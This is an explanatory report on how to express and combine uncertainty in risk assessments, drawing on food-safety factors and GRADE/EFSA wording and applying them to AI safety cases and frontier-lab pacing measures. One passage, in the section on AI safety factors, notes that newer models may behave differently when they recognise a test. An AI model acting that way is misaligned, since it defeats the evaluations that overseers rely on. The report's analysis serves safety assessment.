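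Doubt about a chain can matter much more than the figure calculated from it. Suppose a calculation gives a 0.01% probability of disaster and the panel is 95% sure that the chain is right. The calculation doesn't limit the probability of disaster if the chain is wrong, so the overall probability could be as high as about 5%. If the panel thought disaster was 10% likely with a wrong chain, the total would be about 0.5%, or 50 times the calculated figure.

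### Confidence in AI safety cases

AI developers face the same problem when they argue that a system is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its main claim depends on layers of smaller claims, and the evidence directly supports those in the lowest layer. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to work out how confident a reader should be in the main claim, given the reader's confidence in the smaller ones.

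Barrett and colleagues took a fragment of a published safety case template about cyberattacks. Its main claim is that if AI enables a new kind of attack, the developer will detect it and take the AI offline within seven days. The three smaller claims supporting it are that the developer will detect the attack within one day, update the safety case within the next five and shut the system down within one more. Barrett and colleagues assigned hypothetical probabilities to seven parts of the argument. Three were about what the evidence showed, three were about whether the evidence was trustworthy, and one was about whether the three smaller claims together established the main one.

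| Method | Confidence with the hypothetical probabilities (60–90% for each part) | Confidence each part needs for 95% overall |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the probabilities | About 17% | 99.27% |
| Add the doubts and subtract them from 100% | 0% | 99.29% |

Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100% gives the "and" rule's lower limit. The seven doubts add up to 150%, so the result is negative and the limit is set to zero. This limit holds under any dependence between the claims, as does the 15% in EFSA's example, although Barrett and colleagues describe the limit as assuming independence. Only the 17% depends on that assumption.

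That assumption is doubtful here because, as Barrett and colleagues point out, the same budget and team may support detection, updating and shutdown. A funding cut could weaken all three, and a well-funded team might do all three well, so the true confidence in the claim could be higher or lower than 17%.

The two methods nearly agree when every doubt is small, because small doubts can overlap only slightly. But most parts of an argument about AI, especially those that depend on future events, probably don't warrant 99.3% confidence. The full safety case also has many more than seven parts. Barrett and colleagues conclude that reaching high overall confidence would be very difficult, and that 95% might still be too low where the possible harm is severe.

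Both methods also penalise thoroughness, because adding a claim that is less than certain always lowers the result. A careful safety case with 50 explicit claims can therefore score worse than a careless one with five. Assessors may correct for this by hand, but Barrett and colleagues admit that such adjustments are subjective and make assessments hard to compare. Regulators should therefore be wary of ranking developers by their confidence figures. The calculation is more useful for finding which doubt lowers the result most, so that the developer can investigate it first.

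A confidence figure also has to stay separate from any probability within the claim. For example, someone might be only 80% confident that the chance of serious harm is below 1 in 10,000. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) drafted a safety case for a fictional robot maker that wanted an AI agent to write its code. The main claim had a target of 1 in 10,000, but they recorded that nobody had derived this number or assessed confidence in it, and they judged the case too immature for a confidence assessment.

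The same team also examined the argument in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI built with current techniques would cause human extinction. No such system exists to test, so the evidence is mostly analogy and theory, and many disputable steps separate it from the conclusion. The team suspected that nobody could answer all the serious objections well enough to assess confidence in the argument. A panel working on the catastrophe claim would face a similar difficulty, and multiplying its experts' figures for each step would hide that difficulty.

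## Using default safety factors when data are missing

Food regulators set limits for thousands of chemicals and can't ask a panel of experts for probabilities about each one, so for most chemicals they use a fixed calculation. They take the highest dose that did laboratory animals no harm, divide it by 100, and treat the result as an acceptable daily intake for people. The 100 is an assessment factor, also called a safety factor or uncertainty factor. It allows for differences that nobody has measured for that chemical.

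### Where the factor of 100 came from

The toxicologists Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh proposed dividing by 100 in 1954, according to *Current practice and recommendations for advancing how human variability and susceptibility* are considered. An international committee on food additives adopted the figure in 1958. Bennekou, Allende and colleagues (2026) point out in *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors* that the usual explanation came later. It is that people may be 10 times as sensitive as the animals, and the most sensitive people may be 10 times as sensitive as the average person.

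In 1993 the toxicologist Andrew Renwick split each default factor of 10 into two parts, one for how much of the chemical reaches the body's tissues and one for how strongly the tissues react. WHO adopted the split with a small change, and EFSA uses WHO's version.

| Difference | Amount reaching the tissues | Reaction of the tissues | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between animals and people | 4.0 | 2.5 | 10 |
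| Among people | 3.16 | 3.16 | 10 |

The split lets researchers replace a single default with a measurement. If they measure how much of a chemical reaches the tissues of rats and of people, they can use the measured ratio instead of 4.0 and keep the other three defaults.

Other data gaps need further factors. EFSA listed its default factors in 2012, and Bennekou and colleagues replaced that list in October 2026 but kept most of the values.

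| Gap in the data | Extra factor |
|---|---|
| The animal study lasted about 90 days instead of most of a lifetime | 2 |
| The study lasted about 28 days | 6, if the study was reliable and measured everything relevant |
| Even the lowest dose did harm | The ratio between neighbouring doses in the study |
| A type of study is missing, or the chemical builds up in the body | No default, so experts choose a factor and explain it |

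The factor of 2 is based on a lot of data, but the findings are inconsistent. In one analysis of 289 pesticide evaluations, the no-effect dose in 90-day rat studies was typically 2.5 times the dose in long studies, and in a quarter of cases it was more than five times as high, so a factor of 2 would have been too small for many of them. Bennekou and colleagues attribute much of the gap to experimental design. For example, rats eat less relative to their body weight as they grow, so the same feed gives them a smaller dose in a longer study. A later analysis of 2,200 rat studies found similar no-effect doses whether the studies lasted two weeks or two years.

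### From an animal dose to an acceptable intake

Suppose the highest daily dose of a chemical that did not harm rats in a 90-day study was 30 mg per kilogram of body weight. Dividing this dose by the total factor of 200 (10 × 10 × 2) gives an acceptable daily intake of 0.15 mg per kilogram, or 10.5 mg a day for EFSA's default 70 kg adult. The table shows how one more measurement would change this limit.

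| What researchers know | Total factor | Acceptable intake per kg | For a 70 kg adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the rat study | 200 | 0.15 mg | 10.5 mg |
| The same dose produces equal levels in the tissues of people and rats | 50 | 0.6 mg | 42 mg |
| It produces levels five times as high in people | 250 | 0.12 mg | 8.4 mg |

Using default safety factors gives companies a reason to do more research, since a favourable measurement raises the limit. But the default isn't a worst case, because a measurement can also lower the limit.

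Extra safety factors can determine whether a product is worth selling. In 2025 EFSA proposed a limit of 2 mg a day for cannabidiol (CBD), a compound from cannabis that companies add to food. A critic quoted in NutraIngredients' *EFSA proposes ‘extremely low’ CBD limit, citing safety concerns* (2025) objected that EFSA had divided by 400 instead of the standard 200. Dividing by 200 would have allowed 4 mg a day. The critic predicted that the low limit would put consumers off.

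Even rounding can change the result. *Derivation of a no‐significant‐risk‐level for tetrabromobisphenol A* divides 25.6 mg per kilogram by 100 to get 0.26, then rounds this up to 0.3. EFSA's rule lets assessors round to one digit only if this changes the value by less than 10%, so they would have kept 0.26.

### Chemicals with no toxicity data

When a chemical has no animal study to start from, regulators can use the threshold of toxicological concern, an intake so low that harm is unlikely whatever the chemical's effects. The toxicologist Ian Munro and colleagues laid the basis for it in 1996 by collecting no-effect doses for 613 chemicals and sorting the chemicals into three classes by structure. For each class, they found the dose that 95% of the no-effect doses exceeded and divided it by 100.

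For the most worrying of the three classes, that dose was 0.15 mg per kilogram, so the threshold is 0.0015 mg per kilogram, or about 0.1 mg a day for an adult. Chemicals whose structure suggests that they damage DNA have a threshold 600 times lower. Regulators don't apply these thresholds to some groups, including metals and certain very potent carcinogens. They usually don't ask for tests unless people take in more of a chemical than its threshold, in which case someone has to produce data.

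The method works because an untested chemical resembles hundreds of tested ones. About one chemical in 20 has a no-effect dose below the one Munro's group used, but the factor of 100 still leaves some margin for those chemicals.

### Are multiplied factors too cautious?

Critics have long argued that multiplying several cautious safety factors gives an absurdly cautious result. For any one chemical, it is unlikely both that people are 10 times as sensitive as rats and that some people are 10 times as sensitive as others.

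Replacing each fixed factor with a distribution lets us check this. *Application of probabilistic methods to address variability and uncertainty in estimating risks* describes an early proposal in which the true gap for each factor is typically about 3 and exceeds 10 only 5% of the time. If the gaps are independent and follow the proposal's assumed bell-shaped curve (on a logarithmic scale), the results are as follows.

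| Number of gaps | Fixed factors multiplied | Factor that would be enough 95% of the time | Chance that the fixed factors are too small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 5% |
| 2 | 100 | About 51 | 1% |
| 3 | 1,000 | About 230 | 0.2% |

So the critics are right that caution compounds, if the assumptions hold, but *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* questions those assumptions. Researchers usually assume the gaps are independent without checking, and the choice of distribution can change the conclusion.

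WHO's chemical safety programme (IPCS) published a fuller method in 2014, and Chiu and Slob (2015) explained the reasoning behind it in *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dose–Response Assessment of Human Health Effects*. Decision-makers first choose how large an effect they want to prevent, what share of people may still suffer it, and how confident they want to be. Assessors then combine the distributions to find the dose that meets those choices. For example, they might be 95% confident that, at 0.1 mg per kilogram a day, no more than 1% of people would lose a tenth of their liver function. An ordinary acceptable intake specifies none of these three choices, so readers can't tell how much protection it provides.

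In 2018 Chiu and colleagues applied the WHO method to 1,464 existing American limits for 608 chemicals. Most limits were within a factor of 10 of the dose that gave 95% confidence of affecting no more than 1% of people. At many limits, however, the upper estimate of the share of people affected was several per cent. That is a pessimistic bound rather than a forecast, and many of the limits included extra factors besides the 100. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that the usual factors are far too cautious. The early proposal looks more reassuring partly because it was based on the assumption that a factor of 10 for differences among people is nearly always enough.

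### Mixtures and sensitive groups

Other critics think the factor of 100 is too small. Regulators test and limit chemicals one at a time, but people take in many at once. If ten chemicals damage the liver in the same way and someone consumes each at its limit, the combined effect could resemble that of one chemical at ten times its limit. *Dispelling urban myths* rejects the argument that the factor of 100 leaves enough room for this, because Renwick's numbers were meant to be adequate for one chemical, not to describe the worst case.

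The factor for differences among people may also miss those who differ most. EFSA doesn't apply its ordinary limits to infants under 16 weeks, for whom it has separate guidance. It also makes exceptions for animals with a known weakness. Cats are poor at breaking down certain substances, so assessors may divide the limit for a feed additive by a further 5. They can do this because they know which process cats lack, but a group whose weakness nobody has noticed gets only the standard factor of 10.

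*The Future of Uncertainty Factors With In Vitro Studies Using Human Cells* answers the charge that the factors are arbitrary by arguing that an educated person should not demand more precision than a subject permits. That is a good reason to accept a round number, but it doesn't show that the number should be 100. EFSA seems to agree that 100 should be re-examined. Bennekou and colleagues kept it because regulators use it worldwide and EFSA can't change it alone, but they want an international group to review it. They also recommend investigating distributions, as EFSA did when it drafted the 2012 guidance.

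### EFSA's standardised assessments

Fixed factors let EFSA do much of its work quickly. In a standardised assessment, such as the review of a routine application to sell a pesticide, an approved procedure sets out every step, the studies a company must submit and the factors assessors must apply. Benford and colleagues call the uncertainties that the procedure already allows for "standard". Assessors don't analyse these again, but they do check each part of the assessment for non-standard uncertainties, such as a badly run study or a chemical with unusual properties.

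A data gap is standard if the procedure prescribes a factor for it. If assessors choose the factor by judgement, the gap is non-standard and they must analyse it, as with the extra factor of 2 that EFSA's panel applied to bisphenol A. They consider how the result might change if each non-standard uncertainty were resolved, then give a probability for the combined effect. If these uncertainties are too large, they abandon the standard procedure and carry out an assessment designed for the case.

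The shortcut is only as reliable as the procedure. Benford and colleagues therefore want the people who write a procedure to work out how much uncertainty its cautious assumptions cover. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether those assumptions are cautious enough to cover an additional, unusual problem.

### What a safety factor for AI would need

Toxicologists can divide a dose by a safety factor because dose is a measured quantity and a smaller dose of the same chemical usually does less harm. Many measures of AI are not related to harm in this way, so dividing a benchmark score by 100, for example, does not give a meaningful safe limit.

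The amount of money an agent can move without a person's approval is more like a dose, and it is directly relevant to the agent-failure claim. Suppose that agents in realistic tests caused no serious loss when they could spend up to $1 million. A regulator could divide that amount by 100 and let firms start with a limit of $10,000. This limit would have the same weakness as limits on single chemicals, because a thousand copies of an agent could make the same mistake on the same day. An agent could also do damage without spending anything, for example by deleting records.

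The regulator would also need a reason to divide by 100 rather than by 5 or 5,000. Toxicologists can estimate how much short and long tests differ because they have thousands of pairs of studies to compare. An AI regulator would need a similar record, covering many models, of what developers found before release and what happened afterwards. The record would have to include models that caused no trouble, because a list of accidents alone would make every test look misleading. Past differences between test results and later outcomes might also be a poor guide if newer models behave differently when they recognise a test.

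AI regulators needn't wait for complete data, since toxicologists used the factor of 100 for decades before anyone tested it thoroughly. But Lehman and Fitzhugh could look for a harmless dose in animals, whereas no experiment can establish a harmless level for the catastrophe claim. An AI version of the threshold of toxicological concern would be even harder to develop, because there is no collection of hundreds of similar systems whose dangers are already known.

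### Margins that AI companies use

Some AI companies have built numerical margins into their safety frameworks. Anthropic's first framework, from 2023, called for tests of dangerous abilities whenever a model's effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method) rose fourfold. The tests were meant to give a warning while the model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. Because six is more than four, at least one round of tests should fall within that margin. In the worst case, the model would use up nearly a factor of four before that round, leaving a factor of about 1.5 to cover all other errors, including any difference between the tests and real use.

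More recent proposals measure the safety margin in time. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation that include a speed limit on AI improving itself. A developer that had trained a much stronger model would have to wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before using it to help build the next one, and a government agency could lengthen the wait.

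Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), the company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and used the time to move staff to security work and fix over 18,000 security issues.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses a model of AI progress to estimate how much each measure would delay two milestones. The estimates are medians from very wide distributions, and those for the waiting periods assume the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress.

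| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

By contrast, Lifland's model suggests that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) is harsher and calls the 14-day wait inadequate. Even over six generations of models, the waits would add up to only 84 days. Amodei argues that the short wait at least stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

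Like an assessment factor, a waiting period is a round number that people can apply without a full analysis. But it doesn't increase with the danger. Dividing by 100 gives a more toxic chemical a lower limit, whereas a slightly stronger model and a vastly stronger one would face the same 60 days unless the agency intervened. The wait also covers only one use of the model. Customers could use the model as an agent on the first day, so the rule would do little about the hazard described in the agent-failure claim.

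Developers could base the length of the wait on records of how long after training they discovered each serious fault in their past models. A 14-day wait would be fairly easy to defend if they had found nine out of ten faults within two weeks, but even 90 days would be too short if a typical fault took four months to appear.

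## Wording the result so that readers understand it

Most readers will see only a sentence or two of an assessment's result. GRADE and EFSA both have rules for wording those sentences, and researchers have tested some of the wordings on the public.

### GRADE's verbs

GRADE users can report a finding in one sentence that combines the size of the effect with the certainty of evidence. *GRADE guidelines 26* (Santesso, Glenton and colleagues, 2020) lists the standard verbs. The table shows them for a treatment, X, that may prevent deaths.

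| Certainty of evidence | Large effect | Moderate effect | Small but important effect | Trivial or no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | X results in a large reduction | X reduces deaths | X reduces deaths slightly | X results in little to no difference |
| Moderate | X probably results in a large reduction | X probably reduces deaths | X probably reduces deaths slightly | X probably results in little to no difference |
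| Low | X may result in a large reduction | X may reduce deaths | X may reduce deaths slightly | X may result in little to no difference |
| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain | The same | The same | The same |

Writers judge the size of an effect from the best estimate alone, because the certainty rating already accounts for the width of the confidence interval. Suppose the best estimate is that a treatment raises quality of life by 1.5 points on a scale from 1 to 10, the interval runs from 1.2 points worse to 4.2 points better, and a change of one point matters to patients. If certainty is low, writers would say "the treatment may increase quality of life". Writing "no effect" because the interval includes zero would be wrong.

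The persuasion claim had moderate certainty, so it becomes "Talking with a frontier AI probably shifts adults' policy views more than talking with a skilled human persuader". To follow the template fully, the assessor would also have to decide whether a lead of 4 to 6 points is moderate, small or trivial.

Cochrane has adopted these statements, according to *There is life beyond the statistical significance*. In *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, Pacheco, Rêgo and colleagues (2026) used the verbs to summarise 102 reviews of cannabis medicines. Where a review had no GRADE rating, they reported only whether the difference was statistically significant. This was sensible, because "probably" would have implied a rating that nobody had made. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* advises people who write systematic reviews to state the certainty wherever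 they report a result, including in the abstract.

Santesso and colleagues chose the verbs after three workshops and a survey of 110 people, 72% of whom were specialists in review or guideline methods. They had planned to revise any wording that more than 40% found unacceptable. For low certainty evidence, 50% rejected "appears", which some thought sounded supernatural, and 57% rejected "suggests". They dropped "appears" but kept "the evidence suggests" as an alternative to "may". The survey therefore gives only weak support for the wording of low certainty findings, which will be common in AI. It also measured whether specialists found the wording acceptable and did not test whether other readers understood it.

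GRADE writers may use "likely" instead of "probably" for moderate certainty, but EFSA and the IPCC define "likely" as a range of probability. "Probably" is therefore the better choice when writing for officials who also read EFSA or IPCC reports.

### EFSA's eight expressions

An EFSA assessment can express uncertainty in more ways than a GRADE review. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019) lists eight ways and explains how to present each to different readers. The table also draws on EFSA's checklists for communicators and for assessors.

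| Expression | For lay readers | For technical readers |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified conclusion | Repeat it in the assessors' words | State how much certainty it required |
| Description of a source of uncertainty | Mention that uncertainties exist, then name the main ones | Identify those that affect the conclusion most |
| Words or symbols for the direction or size of uncertainty | Keep the assessors' wording and explain that the conclusion allows for it | Define each symbol in numbers |
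| Inconclusive assessment | State that no conclusion is possible, and briefly why | Describe the gaps responsible |
| Single probability | "90% certain", with exactly what this refers to | The same |
| Approximate probability | The range first, then any verbal term | Use another range if it fits better, without a verbal term |
| Probability distribution | A central estimate and one or two ranges | A table and a box plot |
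| Distribution showing both variability and uncertainty | One selected result, such as "10 in 10,000", with its range | Selected results, and how large each component is |

For lay readers, Hart and colleagues prefer "90% certain" to "90% probability" because it sounds more like a judgement and less like a frequency. They advise against words such as "about", which people interpret differently. They also want writers to state the more probable outcome, because "5% certain that it will happen" could sound like weak support for the event when the experts are 95% certain it won't happen.

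The number should come before the word, as in "66–90% certain (likely)". Hart and colleagues cite an experiment that compared "unlikely", "20% chance", "unlikely (20% chance)" and "20% chance (unlikely)". When the word stood alone or came first, readers tended to pick outcomes at the very end of the possible range or beyond it, as if "unlikely" meant "never". When the number came before the word, their answers fell fairly evenly on both sides of the correct one. Benford and colleagues, writing a year before Hart and colleagues, had put the word first.

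EFSA's own publications show why the number is necessary. EFSA's web page on uncertainty has an older scale on which "extremely unlikely" means 0–1%, but in the current guidance it means 1–5%. A reader who used the older scale to interpret the term could underestimate a risk severalfold.

### Experiments on ratings of evidence

During the Covid-19 pandemic, Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication*, tested how Americans respond to ratings of evidence quality. In two online trials with 2,140 participants in total, people saw a graphic in which eye protection cut the chance of infection from 16% to 5.5%. The researchers randomly varied the label on the evidence. In the first trial, with 949 people, those who saw the evidence rated "low" trusted the information less than those who saw it rated "high", thought eye protection less effective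 and were less inclined to wear it. Labelling the rating "certainty" instead of "quality" made no difference to these answers, although people found "quality" slightly easier to understand.

The second trial, with 1,191 people, added a group who saw no label. The table gives average answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Label on the evidence | Trust in the information | Perceived effectiveness | Intention to wear eye protection |
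|---|---|---|---|
| "Low" quality | 4.07 | 4.11 | 3.48 |
| No label | 4.48 | 4.45 | 3.55 |
| "High" quality | 4.68 | 4.65 | 3.72 |

The differences in intention could be due to chance, and so could the differences between "high" and no label. People apparently treat unlabelled evidence much as they treat good evidence, though Schneider and colleagues also suggest that people may start out neutral and react more strongly to bad news. If a press release about a laboratory test of an AI agent omitted a "low" rating, readers would probably think the evidence was stronger than it is.

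Such a label reduces trust, which may tempt some officials to leave it out, but readers should trust weak evidence less. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) reached a more reassuring conclusion, which is the title of their paper: *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*.

Two newer trials tested GRADE's wording itself. In *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* (2025), Holst, Woloshin and colleagues randomly assigned people in the United States and Norway to summaries of a study on whether wearing glasses prevents Covid-19. One version used GRADE's language, another used plain phrases such as "not very confident", and a third did not explicitly describe the certainty of the evidence. Half of the summaries also gave a margin of error. The researchers analysed answers from 543 Americans and 452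 Norwegians. These are the shares of correct answers among people who saw no margin of error.

| Question | Country | No explicit wording | GRADE wording | Plain wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How sure can we be about the benefit? | United States | 21% | 33% | 37% |
| | Norway | 42% | 42% | 53% |
| Is enough known to be sure? | United States | 67% | 80% | 89% |
| | Norway | 81% | 79% | 82% |

Holst and colleagues conclude that plain wording helped and GRADE's did not. This is a little unfair to GRADE, because its wording did nearly as well as plain wording on the first question in the United States, and the groups had only 70 to 100 people each. The marking was also strict, since the right answer to the first question was "mixed but more unsure than sure" and "very unsure" was marked wrong, although it is a fairly reasonable response to low certainty evidence. Still, no wording did well,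 and even with plain language most American participants failed to answer the first question correctly.

Adding a margin of error had mixed effects. About 27% of those who saw it correctly said that glasses might reduce the risk a little but might also increase it a little, compared with 2% of those who didn't. But among people who read the plain version, adding it reduced the share who answered correctly about the overall certainty from 37% to 28% in the United States and from 53% to 37% in Norway, mainly because readers now thought the evidence was weaker than it was. An assessor writing for the public could therefore put the margin of error in a table instead of the main sentence.

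GRADE users already have a table for this purpose, called a "summary of findings" table. It lists the relative and absolute effects for each important outcome along with the certainty of evidence, according to HIFA's *BMJ* (2025), a post about the last Core GRADE articles. Santesso and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a new format for these tables improved understanding.

### Research on probabilities

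EFSA tested its wordings before it published the guidance. In 2016 it commissioned five focus groups with 39 people, including officials, campaigners, industry representatives and members of the public. In 2017 it ran an online survey in six languages, which drew more than 1,900 responses. Nearly all respondents (96%) thought information about uncertainty was at least helpful, but they disagreed about what form it should take.

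| Group in the survey | Found words most helpful | Found "about 80%" most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Public and media | 35% | 45% |
| Policymakers and campaign groups | 47% | 37% |
| Industry | 46% | 35% |
| Risk assessors | 39% | 38% |

The public's preference for numbers is encouraging, since officials often assume that ordinary readers can't handle them. But French speakers preferred numbers more often than English speakers did, and the mix of professions varied by language, so language may explain part of the difference between groups. Both studies also mainly measured what people liked, which is poor evidence of what they understood.

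The focus groups provide little support for EFSA's preferred form, a range such as 66–90%. Nobody in the public group chose a range, and five of its seven members chose "about 80%", although EFSA advises against "about". EFSA's choice is still defensible, because "about 80%" hides how unsure the experts are. But readers may need help with ranges. In two studies that Hart and colleagues reviewed, roughly one person in five focused on an extreme value. Giving a central estimate and explaining which values are more probable both help.

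Upper limits can also mislead readers, which matters for the catastrophe claim. Experiments on climate forecasts found that when people read that a probability is "less than" a given percentage, they think of reasons why the event won't happen and tend to imagine a probability close to the limit. A reader may therefore take "below 1%" to mean just under 1%. Hart and colleagues tell assessors to give both ends of the range, but they found no study that compared a range with an upper limit alone.

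They also found only four experiments with the kinds of people EFSA advises, such as policymakers. EFSA heard from such people directly in November 2021, at a two-day workshop with risk managers from the European Commission and national authorities. According to *Degree of certainty in scientific advice* (Sahlin, Hart and Zilliacus, 2022), the workshop aimed to improve the information that EFSA gives and help risk managers use it. EFSA reports that the participants stressed that accessible information on uncertainty was useful and suggested improvements. This is some evidence that risk managers want such information, but it doesn't show that they interpret the numbers correctly.

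### Three misreadings

Readers may take "low certainty" to mean "low risk" or "no effect", though the evidence for this is mixed. In Schneider's second trial, the "low" label reduced the perceived effectiveness of eye protection from 4.45 to 4.11, although the graphic showed the same estimate. Some of that drop may be reasonable, since weak studies often exaggerate effects. Holst and colleagues found that neither GRADE nor plain wording changed how much benefit people saw in glasses, though some versions made people less willing to wear them. Both studies concerned a benefit. If readers discount harms in the same way, "low certainty evidence that agents cause large losses" would make the losses seem smaller. Writers can reduce this danger by stating the size of the possible harm separately and adding that weak evidence is not evidence of safety. "The evidence is very uncertain" is also better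 than "we are uncertain", which Santesso's respondents thought readers could misinterpret.

EFSA's preference for "% certain" may add to the confusion, because "5% certain" is a probability but sounds like "low certainty", which is a rating of the evidence. EFSA blurs the two on its web page when it suggests that decision-makers may give advice "little weight" if its conclusion is only 1–10% certain, even though a well-supported 5% probability of disaster deserves a great deal of weight.

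Readers could mistake "may" for a forecast. No experiment here isolates this misreading, but there are signs that the word is unreliable. Respondents to Santesso's survey complained that "may" could also mean "may not". In Holst's trials, the Norwegian for "may reduce" meant roughly "can possibly reduce", because the usual Norwegian word covers both "may" and "can". Across all versions, 25% of Norwegians thought the evidence very unsure, compared with 16% of Americans, and Holst and colleagues suspect that the translation contributed. It is safer to begin with "low certainty evidence suggests", which makes it clear that the sentence is about the evidence. When assessors intend a forecast, they should give a probability.

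Readers may mistake the probability of a conclusion for the share of people harmed. If a report gives a 20% probability that a chatbot harms its users, some may think it harms one user in five. Hart and colleagues warn of this error and of reading "80% certain" as "80% of experts agree", but they acknowledge that research on both is lacking. The closest evidence concerns weather forecasts. When a graphic showed a range of temperatures and gave the probability in a separate key, people tended to focus on one end of the range, apparently because they mistook it for the difference between day and night. Putting the range and its probability together in a sentence reduced this tendency. EFSA's remedy is to use percentages only for certainty and counts for people or animals, as in "90% certain that at most 3 in 10,000 sheep would be affected".

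### The agent-failure claim in both styles

Researchers have tested these wordings on subjects such as food, medicine and the weather, so how readers would take a sentence about AI is an inference. Suppose a panel gives the agent-failure claim an illustrative probability of 10–33% and an illustrative rating of very low certainty. EFSA's rules for lay readers would produce something like this:

> Assuming that AI agents behave in use as they did in tests, the experts are 67–90% certain that no agent acting outside its instructions will cause a single loss above $100 million in 2027.

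GRADE has no template for a single event with a deadline, but an assessor could adapt its wording:

> AI agents acting outside their instructions may cause a single loss above $100 million in 2027, but the evidence is very uncertain.

A minister would learn from the first sentence roughly how probable the experts think the loss is, and could compare that with the level of risk the government accepts. But the sentence might also reassure the minister, because it describes the outcome in which the loss does not happen. In EFSA's focus groups, people kept their view of a risk when the wording emphasised the probable safe outcome, but reconsidered it when the wording emphasised the less probable harm. A journalist might pick one end of the range and write "Experts 90% sure AI agents won't cause huge loss".

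The second sentence, unlike the first, gives no probability. It would probably leave the minister thinking that nobody knows, which could seem like a reason to wait. A journalist could drop its second half and write "AI may cause $100 million loss".

EFSA's rule of stating the more probable outcome works well when the less probable one is a minor problem. For a severe harm, it hides the possibility that matters most to the reader. No focus group had a majority in favour of giving both sides, but a minister needs both here:

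> The experts put the chance of such a loss in 2027 at 10–33%, so they think it more likely that no such loss will happen. Most of their evidence comes from tests, and they assume that agents behave the same way in use.

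## Recommending strong action on low-certainty evidence

A minister who reads that a serious harm is possible but the evidence is weak still has to decide what to do. GRADE panels advise on such decisions, and they grade the strength of their advice separately from the certainty of the evidence. *GRADE guidelines 14* (Andrews, Guyatt and colleagues, 2013) defines two strengths. A panel makes a strong recommendation if it believes that all or almost all informed people would choose the recommended option. It makes a weak, or "conditional", recommendation if it believes that most would but a substantial number wouldn't. Officials can adopt a strong recommendation as policy in most situations, but a conditional one calls for substantial debate first.

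### Strength and certainty

Good evidence often leads to a strong recommendation. Trials show that folate taken before and during pregnancy prevents severe defects of the baby's brain and spine. It is cheap and has no proven side effects, so nearly every informed woman would take it.

But a panel can be sure of the effects and still make only a conditional, or weak, recommendation. After a kidney transplant, the drug tacrolimus preserves the new kidney better than cyclosporine but causes more diabetes, and patients may reasonably differ over which matters more. UpToDate, an electronic medical textbook that uses GRADE, had 991 recommendations based on high-certainty evidence, and 147 of them were weak.

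Two panels can reach opposite recommendations from the same trial. A panel on stroke preferred clopidogrel to aspirin because it placed a high value on a small reduction in strokes. A panel on diseased leg arteries preferred aspirin because it placed a high value on avoiding a large expense. Andrews and colleagues consider both recommendations appropriate because each panel published the values behind its choice.

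When certainty is low, a panel should normally make a conditional recommendation. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* explains that a panel unsure how large the benefits and harms are can rarely be sure that one outweighs the other. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule "under all but special circumstances".

Hormone replacement therapy shows what can go wrong. In the 1990s, weak evidence from observational studies suggested that it substantially reduced heart disease in women after the menopause, and equally weak evidence suggested that it increased breast cancer. Doctors took panels' recommendations of the therapy as strong, and many enthusiastically encouraged their patients to use it. Randomised trials later confirmed the cancer risk but found no benefit to the heart, at least for women well past the menopause. *GRADE guidelines 15* (Andrews,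 Schünemann and colleagues, 2013) argues that a weak recommendation for the therapy, or perhaps even against it, would have been right. Women who worried more about risk could then have declined it.

### The five exceptions

GRADE accepts a discordant recommendation, meaning a strong one that rests on low or very low certainty evidence, in five situations.

| Situation | Medical example | Strong recommendation |
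|---|---|---|
| Life-threatening situation, uncertain benefit | In blastomycosis, a fungal infection, that has spread and threatens life, amphotericin may save more lives than itraconazole (low certainty) but is more toxic (high certainty) | For amphotericin |
| Uncertain benefit, certain harm or cost | Whole-body scans may catch cancer early (low) but lead to false alarms, further tests and expense (high) | Against the scans |
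| Benefits that seem equal, one option clearly less harmful | For an early stomach lymphoma linked to the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, antibiotics seem to work as well as radiotherapy or removing the stomach (low) and do less harm (high) | For antibiotics |
| Benefits known to be equal, one option possibly more harmful | Several drugs control high blood pressure in pregnancy equally well (high), but two types, ACE inhibitors and angiotensin receptor blockers, may do more harm (low) | Against those two types |
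| Possible catastrophic harm | Testosterone helps men who have too little of it (high) but may promote prostate cancer (low) | Against testosterone for men who have prostate cancer or show signs of it |

Andrews and colleagues argue that in all five cases, the panel should expect little regret if later evidence proved its recommendation wrong. The lymphoma case is the clearest, because a patient whose antibiotics fail can still have radiotherapy. A pregnant woman who avoided ACE inhibitors needlessly has lost nothing, because the other drugs worked just as well.

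Regret is harder to judge for testosterone. If the suspected link with cancer proved false, some men would have gone without a real benefit for years. A panel can call that a small regret only if it values avoiding cancer much more than strength and wellbeing.

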